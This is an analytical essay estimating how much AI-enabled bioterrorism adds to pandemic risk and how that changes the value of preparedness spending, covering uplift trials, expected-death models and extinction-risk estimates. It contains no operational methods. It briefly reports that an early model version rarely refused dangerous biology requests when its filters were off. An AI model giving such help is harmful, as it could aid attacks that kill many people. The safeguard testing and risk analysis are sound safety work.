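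Without AI, the number of capable biology PhDs is 150,000 times 20 percent times 67 percent, or about 20,000. If 0.3 in a million of them try each year, the chance of an attack is 0.6 percent a year. The other two groups bring the total to 0.8 percent. Righetti assumes that one release in five becomes an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.16 percent. The full model, which runs many simulations with different values for each input, gives 0.15 percent.

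With AI, the same steps give a risk of about 1.1 percent, and the simulations give 1.0 percent. The number of capable people grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk grows only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely to try. AI also shifts the main source of risk from biology PhDs, who account for about three-quarters of it without AI, to science and engineering graduates, who account for about three-fifths of it with AI.

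An average epidemic in the model kills 2.5 million people, a figure that Righetti based on natural pandemics. AI raises expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These are the middle results of the simulations, and the average would be higher because a few simulations produce far higher numbers. In a third scenario, AI also helps attackers find a more dangerous virus, and expected deaths reach about 50,000 a year.

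The margins of error are very wide. Righetti's 90 percent intervals for the yearly chance of an epidemic are 0.02 to 1.4 percent without AI and 0.15 to 13 percent with it, so they overlap considerably. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower estimates. The next table compares the yearly risks from the model and the surveys.

| Estimate | Event | Without the AI advance | With it |
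|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Human-caused, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues, all respondents | Human-caused, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Righetti | Lone attacker, over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Righetti's reviewers | Lone attacker, over 10,000 deaths | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The increases range from about twofold to sevenfold, but each assumes a different advance in AI. Righetti's scenario requires a trial to find that AI enables an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus within three months. The Active Site trial found no increase in the share of participants who completed its core tasks, but it does not quite rule out an increase of that size. At the top of its margin of error, AI would have raised the success rate 2.6-fold, from 6.6 percent to about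 17 percent.

The model's weakest input is its estimate of how many people would want to cause an epidemic. Righetti found little evidence on this and noted that experts disagree. Sceptics can reasonably say that the model turns a guess into a precise-looking number. History provides little evidence about the risk, because fifty years without a deliberate epidemic would be likely even if the yearly risk were 1 percent.

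Many people who want to cause an epidemic would also give up. Righetti estimated from past terrorist plots and a survey that only about a third of those who spend a month on such a project would continue for three months, and 8 percent for a year. AI would therefore have to make the work much faster, not just possible, to help most of them. This is a good reason to doubt that small improvements in chatbots matter much, but a large improvement could matter a great deal because it would help people who now give up.

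### The evidence in late 2026

AI models have improved considerably since the Active Site trial. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's latest flagship model scored about 61 percent on the virology troubleshooting test, against 21.6 percent for human experts. It did slightly better than its predecessor on some biology tests and worse on others, so SecureBio did not see a sudden jump in ability. SecureBio found that an early version rarely refused one kind of dangerous request when OpenAI's outer filters were switched off, but OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every time.

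A score of 61 percent is weak evidence of what a novice could do in a laboratory. Models had already overtaken experts on this test when the trial took place, yet they did not help people complete the core tasks. METR argues that such tests were useful while AI did worse than experts, because a low score was reassuring. Now that scores are high, only more trials can show how much the models help people, and METR wants one about every six months. Parry and colleagues' respondents expected 7 percent of the AI group to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. However, forecasters previously expected AI to reach high test scores years later than it did, and they greatly overestimated its effect in the laboratory.

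A Stanford team reported in August 2026 that it had used generative AI to design a synthetic virus not found in nature, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). Earlier work had used a different kind of generative AI to design bacteriophages. The Stanford result matters more for Righetti's third scenario, in which attackers start with a more dangerous virus, than for lone novices.

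Bettelheim and Owens also report a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70 percent of whom thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two or three years. The result shows that the concern is widespread, but not how large the increase in risk is.

The best evidence of how people use the models is Anthropic's report on misuse, which describes five biological cases. All involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. Two cases were about research that could make viruses more dangerous, one was about how a family of viruses evades the immune system, and two were about toxins. The scientists were in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models, and several had links to state programmes.

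Claude helped some of them more than others. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with it while planning experiments on bird flu, but Anthropic's filters had confined the work to its weakest models, and the company judged the help mostly clerical. In another case, a more capable model drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. Anthropic says the cases are evidence of potentially dangerous research with links to states, "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". It also says that, unlike with its 2025 models, it can no longer be sure that its newest models would give little help to sophisticated users.

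These scientists differ from the novices in the Active Site trial and the lone attackers in Righetti's model because they already have laboratories, materials and training. They can therefore recognise bad advice and use good advice. Righetti left out state programmes and larger groups, and suggests treating the estimates as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI. Trials with novices cannot measure the rest of that risk, and METR warns that trials with teams of experts would be much harder to run.

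## How much does that added risk raise the value of preparedness?

A stockpile of masks could save lives in a natural pandemic and in a deliberate one. Its benefit is therefore a sum with one term for each threat:

yearly benefit = Σ (yearly probability × deaths × fraction of those deaths that the measure prevents)

The expected annual deaths from a threat are its annual probability times the deaths it would cause. To find a measure's benefit, multiply each threat's expected deaths by the share the measure would prevent, then add the results. Suppose natural pandemics kill an average of 400,000 people a year, AI-enabled attacks add 12,000, and a measure would prevent 20 percent of the deaths in a natural pandemic but only 10 percent in an attack. The measure would prevent an average of 400,000 × 0.2 + 12,000 × 0.1 = 81,200 deaths a year. Without the AI-enabled attacks it would prevent 80,000,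 so the added risk makes the measure 1.5 percent more valuable. If it prevented 40 percent of the deaths in an attack, the increase would be 6 percent.

How much the added risk raises a measure's value therefore depends heavily on how well the measure works against engineered pathogens. If it works equally well against natural and engineered pathogens, the increase depends only on the size of the loss from each.

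### Deaths compared with deaths

In Righetti's model of lone attackers, AI that coaches people through laboratory work and planning adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. If AI also helps attackers find a more dangerous virus, it adds about 48,000. The table compares these numbers with three estimates of the natural loss: the simulations by Madhav and colleagues, the influenza estimate based on the record since 1700, and the 400,000 deaths a year implied by Glennerster and colleagues' mortality figure. Madhav and colleagues excluded attacks and laboratory accidents, so adding the AI risk to their total does not count any deaths twice.

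| Natural loss, deaths a year | AI as coach (+12,000) | AI also finds viruses (+48,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million (Madhav and colleagues) | 0.5% | 2% |
| 720,000 (influenza only) | 2% | 7% |
| 400,000 (Glennerster and colleagues) | 3% | 12% |

The choice of estimate for natural pandemics changes the result about sixfold, more than the choice between the two AI scenarios does. If REPPARE is right that the simulations exaggerate natural pandemics, AI adds a larger percentage to the value of preparedness. But the total case for preparedness is weaker, because the estimated risk from natural pandemics falls while the number of lives at risk from AI stays the same.

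Using estimates from the eleven experts and superforecasters who reviewed Righetti's work would roughly halve the figures in the first column. Their median estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year, an increase of 6,000.

Additions of this size make little difference to the case for a programme that is already an excellent investment. Spare vaccine capacity has benefits about 16 times its costs, and a 3 percent increase in benefits would raise that to about 16.5. The AI risk could change the decision only for programmes that the risk of natural pandemics almost justifies. A 12 percent addition makes a programme worth funding if it already returned at least 89 cents per dollar, and with a 3 percent addition that threshold is 97 cents.

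### Why the dollar totals mislead

Comparing the published dollar figures instead of deaths makes the added risk look about five times as large relative to natural pandemics. Righetti values the added deaths at about $100 billion a year in the first scenario and $440 billion in the second. Those sums are 14 and 62 percent of the $712 billion that Glennerster and colleagues give for natural pandemics.

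Most of the gap comes from using different values for a statistical life. Righetti used $8.75 million, following American government guidance, and rounded the total for 12,000 deaths to $100 billion. Glennerster and colleagues used $1.3 million, a figure for the whole world, where most people have much lower incomes and can pay less to reduce a risk. Comparing the two totals therefore counts a death in an attack almost seven times as heavily as a death in a natural pandemic.

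Values of $1.3 million and $8.75 million per death are both defensible, and Righetti lists several others, including $3 million, but the comparison makes sense only if both threats get the same value. At $1.3 million per death, the 12,000 deaths represent a loss of $16 billion, which is 3 percent of the $519 billion that Glennerster and colleagues assign to deaths from natural pandemics. At $8.75 million, the loss from natural pandemics grows to $3.5 trillion, and the ratio is still 3 percent. A higher value per death strengthens the case for any life-saving measure, but it does not make the AI threat a larger part of that case.

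Righetti's headline figure includes only deaths, while the $712 billion also includes lost output and schooling. In an appendix, Righetti estimates that pandemics cause about $570,000 in economic damage per death. Adding that to the $1.3 million for the death itself gives $1.87 million, or about $22 billion for 12,000 deaths. That is 3 percent of $712 billion, so including economic harm hardly changes the ratio.

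### Medians and means

The comparison in deaths makes the AI risk look too small because it uses Righetti's central figures, which are medians. An expected loss is a mean, which can be many times higher than the median when a few outcomes are far worse than the rest.

Righetti gave the reviewers an example. An epidemic has a 50 percent chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40 percent chance of killing 100,000 and a 10 percent chance of killing 10 million. Nine times out of ten it kills 100,000 people or fewer, but the mean is 5,000 + 40,000 + 1,000,000, or about 1 million. (The mean that Righetti gives is 1.4 million, which would be right if the middle outcome were 1 million deaths.)

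The same thing happens in the model. AI as a coach raises the median yearly chance of an epidemic by 0.9 percentage points, and an average epidemic kills 2.5 million people. Multiplying the two gives 22,500 deaths a year, almost twice the 12,000 in the table. Even this is too low, because the yearly chance is also a median.

The published percentiles allow a rough correction. For expected deaths with AI as a coach, the 5th percentile is 1,200 a year, the median 14,000 and the 95th percentile 305,000. If the results follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice for quantities with a long upper tail, then

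mean = median × e^(σ²/2), where σ ≈ ln(305,000 ÷ 1,200) ÷ 3.29 ≈ 1.68

The 3.29 is the number of standard deviations between the 5th and 95th percentiles. The mean is about four times the median, or 58,000 deaths a year. Without AI, the same method gives about 8,000, so AI adds about 50,000 deaths a year instead of 12,000. If AI also finds viruses, it adds roughly 200,000 instead of 48,000.

| Natural loss, deaths a year | AI as coach (about +50,000) | AI also finds viruses (about +200,000) |
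|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 2% | 8% |
| 720,000 | 7% | 28% |
| 400,000 | 12% | 50% |

These percentages are a fairer comparison because the estimates for natural pandemics are already means, and rare disasters account for most of their size. *The Inclusive Cost of Pandemic Influenza Risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers) found that about 95 percent of the expected cost comes from pandemics that would kill more than 7 million people. Counting the worst cases for influenza but not for attacks would bias the result.

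Awkwardly, greater uncertainty about the inputs raises the corrected estimate. If Righetti had widened the input ranges around the same medians, the mean would have gone up without any new evidence of danger. The mean depends mostly on the top of each range, which is a guess, so a sceptic can fairly object to it. But ignoring the upper tail would mean being certain that those guesses are wrong, and nobody has the evidence for that either.

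On Righetti's assumptions, there is a small chance that AI-enabled attacks would be as serious a threat as natural pandemics. With AI as a coach, one simulation in twenty gives at least 305,000 deaths a year, three-quarters of the lowest estimate for natural pandemics. If AI also finds viruses, one in twenty gives at least 984,000, which is higher than two of the three natural estimates.

Such high results require several inputs to be high together. Righetti tested this for science and engineering graduates. If only their laboratory success rate rises to 10 percent, the median stays below 10,000 deaths a year. If only the share of graduates who try rises to one in a million, the median stays below 33,000. If both rise, it exceeds 100,000.

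### What the model leaves out

Besides states and organised groups, Righetti's model leaves out accidents, which could become more common if AI led more people to work with dangerous viruses for legitimate reasons. It also leaves out attacks with agents that do not spread from person to person, such as anthrax.

Nobody has a good estimate of how much these omissions matter. States and large groups have more money and better scientists than a lone attacker, so they could do more harm. However, Righetti chose lone attackers partly because better-resourced groups may already be able to make a dangerous virus, in which case AI would help them less. That argument is weaker if AI helps experts design something worse than any known pathogen.

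*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports expert forecasts for all human-caused epidemics. The median estimate of the annual risk was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI did very well on a virology test. If such an epidemic killed 2.5 million people on average, the extra 1.2 percentage points would add roughly 30,000 expected deaths a year. That is 1 to 8 percent of the estimates for natural epidemics, so the AI risk is still much smaller than the natural one, even when it includes all human-caused epidemics.

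Righetti's scenarios also omit safeguards, which would lower the estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's scenario where AI enables half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, the experts' median estimate was 1.25 percent a year. It fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies made it hard to trick their models into giving dangerous help and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, these safeguards would cut the added deaths from about 24,000 a year to 2,500. How much the risk from AI raises the value of preparedness therefore depends partly on how well governments and companies prevent attacks.

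### How likely would attacks have to be?

Because the estimates are so uncertain, it helps to turn the calculation around and work out how frequent attacks would have to be to double the case for preparedness. For a measure that works equally well against both threats, the added loss would have to equal the natural one:

added yearly chance = natural loss ÷ average deaths per deliberate epidemic

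Righetti assumes an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, or 10 million if AI helps attackers find a more dangerous virus.

| Natural loss, deaths a year | If an epidemic kills 2.5 million | If an epidemic kills 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 100% | 25% |
| 720,000 | 29% | 7% |
| 400,000 | 16% | 4% |

In the first row, attackers would have to cause an epidemic of 2.5 million deaths every year. Even with the lowest natural estimate, they would have to cause one about every six years. Righetti's median estimate of the increase in the yearly chance is only about 1 percentage point in either scenario, and the experts' median is 1.2 points.

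The easiest condition in the table to meet is a 4 percent chance of an epidemic that kills 10 million people. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, puts the yearly chance of a respiratory pandemic with about 10 million deaths at 4.2 percent. Attackers would therefore have to cause disasters of that size about as often as they occur naturally. That rate is within Righetti's margins of error, which reach about 15 percent a year when AI also finds viruses, but it is far above the central estimate.

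Deadlier attacks could also double the value of preparedness, even if they were no more frequent. If AI adds 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic, the average one would have to kill 44 million people to match the lowest estimate for natural epidemics and about 280 million to match the highest. So AI doubles the value of preparedness only if attacks are much more common than the median forecast, or if the average attack is worse than COVID-19, which caused an estimated 27 million excess deaths. Some people who expect attacks that deadly are thinking of pathogens that could threaten human survival.

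The average death toll is open to dispute. Righetti compared several sources, most of which implied an average of 1–4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Leaving out epidemics with more than 100 million deaths lowered this range to 0.4–1.1 million. A sceptic who excludes attacks that large should do the same for natural pandemics, which would remove almost half of the loss in the simulations by Madhav and colleagues.

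Even a small increase in risk can justify somewhat more spending. If each doubling of the budget prevents the same additional share of deaths, the best budget grows in proportion to the expected loss. Suppose the $31.1 billion a year that the World Health Organization and the World Bank proposed is the right amount for natural pandemics alone. A 3 percent increase in expected loss would then justify spending about $0.9 billion more a year, and a 12 percent increase would justify about $3.7 billion more.

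### When the risk arrives

A yearly average doesn't show when the danger will come, which matters because some measures take much longer to prepare than others. Glennerster and colleagues note that vaccines take longer to develop and manufacture at scale than treatments, tests or masks.

Timing affects the comparison between two measures with the same cost over ten years. Suppose a stockpile of masks takes one year to build and then prevents 10 percent of deaths, while a new vaccine programme takes five years and then prevents 20 percent. These percentages are illustrative. The table gives the deaths each would prevent if AI added 50,000 expected deaths a year during different periods.

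| Period of added risk | Stockpile, ready from year 2 | Vaccine, ready from year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Years 7 to 10 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Years 2 to 10 | 45,000 | 50,000 |
| Years 2 to 6 | 25,000 | 10,000 |

If the risk arrives late, both measures are ready and the vaccine prevents twice as many deaths as the stockpile. If the risk arrives in the second year and stays, the vaccine prevents only slightly more, because it isn't ready for the first four years of risk. The stockpile is clearly better only if the risk arrives early and then passes, perhaps because safeguards improve.

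Including natural pandemics weakens this effect. If they kill 400,000 people a year, the stockpile would prevent 360,000 natural deaths over the ten years and the vaccine 400,000. Adding the last row of the table brings the totals to 385,000 for the stockpile and 410,000 for the vaccine. The stockpile would prevent more deaths than the vaccine only if AI added more than about 130,000 deaths a year between years 2 and 6. That is well above the corrected estimate for AI as a coach but below the one for AI that also finds viruses. A horizon longer than ten years would favour the vaccine further.

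There is some reason to plan for the added risk to arrive early. AI reached high test scores years sooner than experts had forecast, although it then helped novices in the laboratory less than the experts expected. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey about all kinds of AI catastrophe, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt.

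Uncertainty about the date favours slow measures as well as quick ones. A government that expects a year's warning can wait for better evidence before building a stockpile that takes a year, but not before starting a vaccine programme that takes five.

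## How much rests on the worst possible outcomes?

An average epidemic in Righetti's model kills 2.5 million people. If AI adds 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of such an epidemic, it adds 25,000 expected deaths a year. If AI also creates a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 5 billion people, that adds another 500,000 expected deaths a year. This attack is 100 times less likely than the added epidemic, but it adds 20 times as many expected deaths. Its expected deaths also exceed the lowest estimate for natural pandemics.

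Researchers who study existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) think such outcomes deserve most of the attention. Whether they are right depends on how likely these outcomes are and whether the calculation includes future generations.

### Three ways to estimate extinction risk

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie tried in 2017 to put numbers on this. They accepted that extinction from disease is unlikely, because a pathogen would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and defeat every countermeasure. But disease has come close to destroying whole peoples. The Western Abenaki of North America lost 98 percent of their population after contact with Europeans. With no record of human extinction to work from, Millett and Snyder-Beattie used three methods:

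- **Survey.** At a 2008 conference in Oxford, the median participant gave a 2 percent chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100.
- **Laboratory research.** An earlier study had estimated the yearly chance that American research on dangerous pathogens would accidentally cause a pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled it to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover the rest of the world, which gave 0.016 to 0.8 percent. They then assumed that 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics would end in extinction.
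- **Power law.** In past terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, an attack ten times as deadly was about a third as likely. If that pattern continues, 1 attack in 70,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. They assumed one attack a year, and a 10 percent chance that so many deaths would lead to extinction. They also applied the method to wars.

Multiplying each result by a population of 8 billion gives the expected deaths among people now alive.

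| Method | Yearly chance of extinction | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 200 in a million | 1.6 million |
| Laboratory research | 0.016 to 0.8 in a million | 130 to 6,400 |
| Power law, terrorism | 1.4 in a million | 11,000 |
| Power law, war | 0.5 in a million | 4,000 |

Only the survey implies that extinction is as serious a threat to living people as natural pandemics are. The table leaves out disasters that would kill billions without causing extinction, but under the power law for terrorism, attacks that kill 5 billion people account for only about 70,000 expected deaths a year.

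Millett and Snyder-Beattie reached a much more dramatic result by counting future generations. If 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth at any time for the next 1.6 million years, extinction would cost about 10¹⁶ years of life. They assumed that $250 billion spent on health systems would, over a century, prevent 20 percent of the deaths from ordinary attacks and 1 percent of the extinction risk. Their formula is:

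cost per year of life = *C* ÷ (*N* × *L* × *R*)

The cost per year of life saved is *C* ÷ (*N* × *L* × *R*), where *C* is the cost, *N* the expected number of events in a century, *L* the years of life lost in each and *R* the share prevented. Using the terrorism power law, this is $250 billion ÷ (0.00014 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01), or about $18. It is 13 cents using the survey and $31 to $1,600 using the laboratory method. Preventing attacks that kill 10,000 to 100,000 people costs at least $250,000 per year of life saved.

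The advantage mostly disappears when benefits to distant generations are heavily discounted. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the cost per year of life saved is $190,000 to $500,000 under the power laws and at least $330,000 under the laboratory method. American health economists often consider anything below $100,000 good value, and only the survey's estimate is that low. The paper states that a yearly extinction risk above 1 in 10,000 would be enough, but its results imply that about 1 in 400,000 is enough. The 1 percent reduction is also a guess, and halving it would double every cost.

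### Natural and technological risk

Snyder-Beattie, who now works on biosecurity at the funder Coefficient Giving, assumes that more than 99 percent of biological extinction risk comes from technology. Natural selection favours pathogens that reproduce rather than ones that kill everyone. Humanity's long survival also limits how high the natural risk can be.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used how long humans have survived to calculate an upper limit on the yearly risk of natural extinction. If that risk is μ, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. With a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, and with a risk of 1 in 87,000 it would be one in ten. Applying the same one-in-ten standard to the 2 million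 years since the genus *Homo* appeared gives a limit of 1 in 870,000.

Only a species that survived can do this calculation, which might bias the result. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that in their simplest model the bias could at most roughly double the limit. The bias could be severe if intelligent observers always needed a fixed, very long time to evolve, but the researchers consider that implausible. The limit also applies only to dangers that are no greater now than they were for our ancestors, so it may not hold for natural diseases, which air travel helps spread.

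Technology's share of the risk depends on the size of both the natural and the technological risk. If the natural risk were at its upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year, the technological risk would have to be about 1 in 8,800 a year, or 1.1 percent a century, to make up 99 percent of the total. With the power-law estimate for terrorism, the two risks would be nearly equal. The true natural risk may be far lower than the limit, but the 99 percent figure still relies on judgement about technology. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, Snyder-Beattie also argues that deliberate misuse is much more likely to cause the worst catastrophes than accidents by well-intentioned people, but he admits that this breakdown relies on "vibes and heuristics".

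### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are an extreme example of a danger that nature could not produce. Many molecules in living things have a left-handed or right-handed form, like gloves. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, while DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of all these molecules. Nobody has made one, and ordinary life could not evolve into one, according to *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), from the World Health Organization (WHO).

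Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might fail too. A mirror bacterium could then infect people, animals and plants, and persist in the environment. Most existing antibiotics would not work, and no vaccine would exist at first. In December 2024, 38 scientists said that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

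WHO reports that the ability to create mirror life is probably at least a decade away. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), participants disagreed about whether mirror cells could survive in nature and how immune systems would respond, and one noted a lack of evidence for assessing the threat. None of the methods above can provide a probability for this threat, because neither past attacks nor humanity's long survival involved anything like mirror life.

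### A case that counts only people alive today

Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's distant future, often argue that extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think this argument goes too far for a democracy. It would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept them. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending. Their calculation for the United States has four steps:

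1. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risks over the next century at 10 percent for an AI catastrophe, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. Together they make about 17 percent, or 1.85 percent per decade.
2. A programme costing less than $400 billion over ten years would lower the risk in that decade by 0.1 percentage points.
3. A catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of 9 billion people, so the programme would save an average of 181,500 American lives.
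4. At $7 million per statistical life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

The benefit is 1.6 times the cost. About 80 percent of the benefit would go to Americans alive in 2025, so the benefit to them alone is still 1.3 times the cost.

The arithmetic is right, but biological measures account for about $300 billion of the $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise, while engineered pandemics account for only about a sixth of the risk. If the programme reduced every risk by the same proportion, the biological part would be worth only about $106 billion. For that part to break even, it would have to remove 15 percent of the risk from engineered pandemics. This threshold falls to 6 percent with the US Department of Transportation's main value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 percent.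 The chance of 5 billion deaths should also be higher than Ord's estimate, which covers only catastrophes from which humanity never recovers.

A ratio of 1.6 may also be too low for a government to act on. Public projects often cost more and achieve less than planned, and other health programmes may offer several dollars of benefit per dollar. Shulman and Thornley reply that they deliberately chose harsh assumptions. With the higher value per life and lower discount rate, the ratio rises to 4 for the same reduction of 0.1 percentage points. They consider a 0.5-point reduction more realistic, which would raise the ratio above 20. However, they offer little support for even the 0.1-point reduction beyond their judgement that it is a low bar. A 0.01-point reduction would make the programme a poor investment under any of these assumptions.

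Shulman and Thornley's argument from COVID-19 does not depend on forecasting an unprecedented disaster. One estimate puts the pandemic's cost to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. The biological measures would cost about $30 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley assume one such pandemic per century, so the measures would have to prevent a fifth of them to achieve that reduction. If the yearly chance is instead 2 to 3 percent, as in simulations by Madhav and colleagues, preventing a fifth would be worth $64 billion to $96 billion a year. With Marani and colleagues' corrected interval of 129 years, it would be worth $25 billion a year, which is less than the measures would cost.

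### Why large catastrophes cannot be assessed one at a time

Governments usually weigh each project's costs and benefits separately. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, showed that this method can fail when projects are large relative to the economy. In their simplest example, each of two disasters will halve people's future consumption (what they can spend on goods and services). Preventing either disaster costs 35 percent of consumption, now and later. People would pay up to 40 percent to prevent either one, so each project seems worthwhile on its own. But people who have already given up 35 percent are poorer, so a second sacrifice hurts them more.

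In the table, welfare is −(1 ÷ consumption now + 1 ÷ consumption later), so numbers closer to zero are better.

| | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Preventing exactly one disaster is best. The threat of a second disaster also has an opposite effect: it raises what people would pay to prevent the first from 33 percent to 40, because it makes them value their remaining consumption more.

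Martin and Pindyck also compared seven real threats, using what they call very rough numbers. Preventing a severe natural pandemic was worthwhile at both levels of risk aversion they tried. Preventing bioterrorism was worthwhile only at the lower level, even though its benefit exceeded its cost at both. They assumed that a bioterrorist attack would kill few people and reduce consumption by 3 percent, so this result does not apply to an engineered pandemic. Their cost estimates for both threats include fast vaccine production, which a government would need to buy only once.

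Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost about 0.3 percent of American consumption, so this problem hardly affects it. The problem would matter if governments tried to eliminate several large risks completely. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, estimated that Americans should be willing to give up around 10 percent of consumption to end the threat of pandemics. They warn that the value of a statistical life is misleading at this scale, because it implies that the American population is worth about four times the country's output over the next 40 years. Using much lower values per life, they still estimate 4 to 9 percent.

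### Invented probabilities and unlimited stakes

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Exaggerating the risks part 13* that common estimates of a 1.0 to 3.3 percent risk of biological existential catastrophe by 2100 are too high. The 2008 survey gives some reason to agree. Its participants put the risk of extinction from a natural pandemic at 0.05 percent by 2100, or about 1 in 180,000 a year. That is almost five times the upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year for extinction from all natural causes combined, so they may have overestimated the risk from engineered pandemics too.

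The power-law estimate is also sensitive to its assumptions. If the exponent were 0.71, as Marani and colleagues found for natural epidemics, instead of 0.5, attacks with 5 billion deaths would be about 100 times less likely. The formula describes attacks that kill at least one person. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one such attack a year, but only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents on their list killed anyone.

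They reply that past attacks reveal little about future technology, and that uncertainty about the risk shouldn't reassure us. Suppose someone is 99 percent confident in a model that puts the yearly risk at one in a billion, but gives a 1 percent chance to a model that puts it at 1 in 10,000. The average is about one in a million, a thousand times the first model's estimate. This is a good reason not to treat the risk as zero, but the average depends almost entirely on the more alarming model, even if the evidence for that model is weak.

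Thorstad (2023) objects in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that calculations like Millett and Snyder-Beattie's overstate the stakes by ignoring the other dangers humanity would still face. If the risk of extinction from all causes were 20 percent every century, humanity could expect to last about 500 more years, not 1.6 million. Preventing extinction today would then save about one two-thousandth as many years of life, and the power-law model's cost per year of life saved would rise from between $18 and $50 to between $36,000 and $100,000.

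Longtermists can answer that the risk may fall. Even a 1 percent chance that humanity becomes safe and lasts 1.6 million years adds 16,000 years to its expected lifespan. A government can avoid this dispute by counting only people now alive, as Shulman and Thornley do. The worst possible outcome is then about 8 billion deaths, and a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of it equals only eight expected deaths a year.

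### Without the extinction estimates

Someone who rejects every estimate of extinction risk still has to consider attacks that kill tens or hundreds of millions. A pandemic as deadly as the 1918 influenza would kill at least 87 million people in today's population, so a death toll of 100 million is close to what people have already experienced. A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an attack that deadly would add 100,000 expected deaths a year, a quarter of the lowest estimate of expected yearly deaths from natural pandemics.

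The argument from COVID-19 also still holds. With Marani and colleagues' lower pandemic frequency, the American biological programme returns 83 cents per dollar, so deliberate attacks would have to add about a fifth to the expected loss to make it worthwhile. The corrected averages from Righetti's model add between 2 and 50 percent. AI could therefore make the programme worthwhile, but so could slightly more effective measures. If they prevented a quarter of pandemics instead of a fifth, the programme would pay for itself without any attacks.

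## Does an attacker who can choose the pathogen change what to buy?

An attacker can pick a pathogen that a country's vaccines do not cover, which economists who study terrorism call substitution. Evolution does not respond to what a government has stockpiled. The MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt (2026), in *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid*, argues that defences which usually work against evolution will fail against "a competent attacker who can see and design around them".

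### Ten virus families

Suppose the next pandemic is equally likely to come from any of ten virus families, and would kill the same number of people whichever family it came from. A government has vaccines or drugs ready for six of the families, and each would prevent 80 percent of deaths from the family it targets. In a natural pandemic, the government has a six-in-ten chance of having the right one, so expected deaths fall by 0.6 × 80 = 48 percent.

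The table shows how the same stockpile would perform against different attackers. The last column is for a barrier, such as a mask or an air filter, that prevents 30 percent of deaths whatever the pathogen. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Threat | Deaths prevented by the six countermeasures | Deaths prevented by the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | 48% | 30% |
| Attacker who can make only the six covered families | 80% | 30% |
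| Attacker who can make all ten but does not know what the government holds | 48% | 30% |
| Attacker who can make all ten and knows what the government holds | 0% | 30% |

Covering a seventh family would prevent another 8 percent of deaths in natural pandemics, and so would each one after that. Against an attacker who can choose the pathogen, covering the seventh, eighth and ninth would prevent no deaths, because the attacker could choose a family that was still uncovered. Covering the tenth would then prevent 80 percent of deaths, provided that there are only ten families.

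In general, the expected loss from nature is an average over the families, while a well-informed attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible picks the maximum:

expected deaths in a natural pandemic = Σ *pᵢ* × *Dᵢ* × (1 − *cᵢ*)

deaths in an attack = the largest *Dᵢ* × (1 − *cᵢ*)

Here *pᵢ* is the chance that a pandemic comes from family *i*, *Dᵢ* is the number of people it would kill without countermeasures, and *cᵢ* is the share of those deaths that countermeasures prevent.

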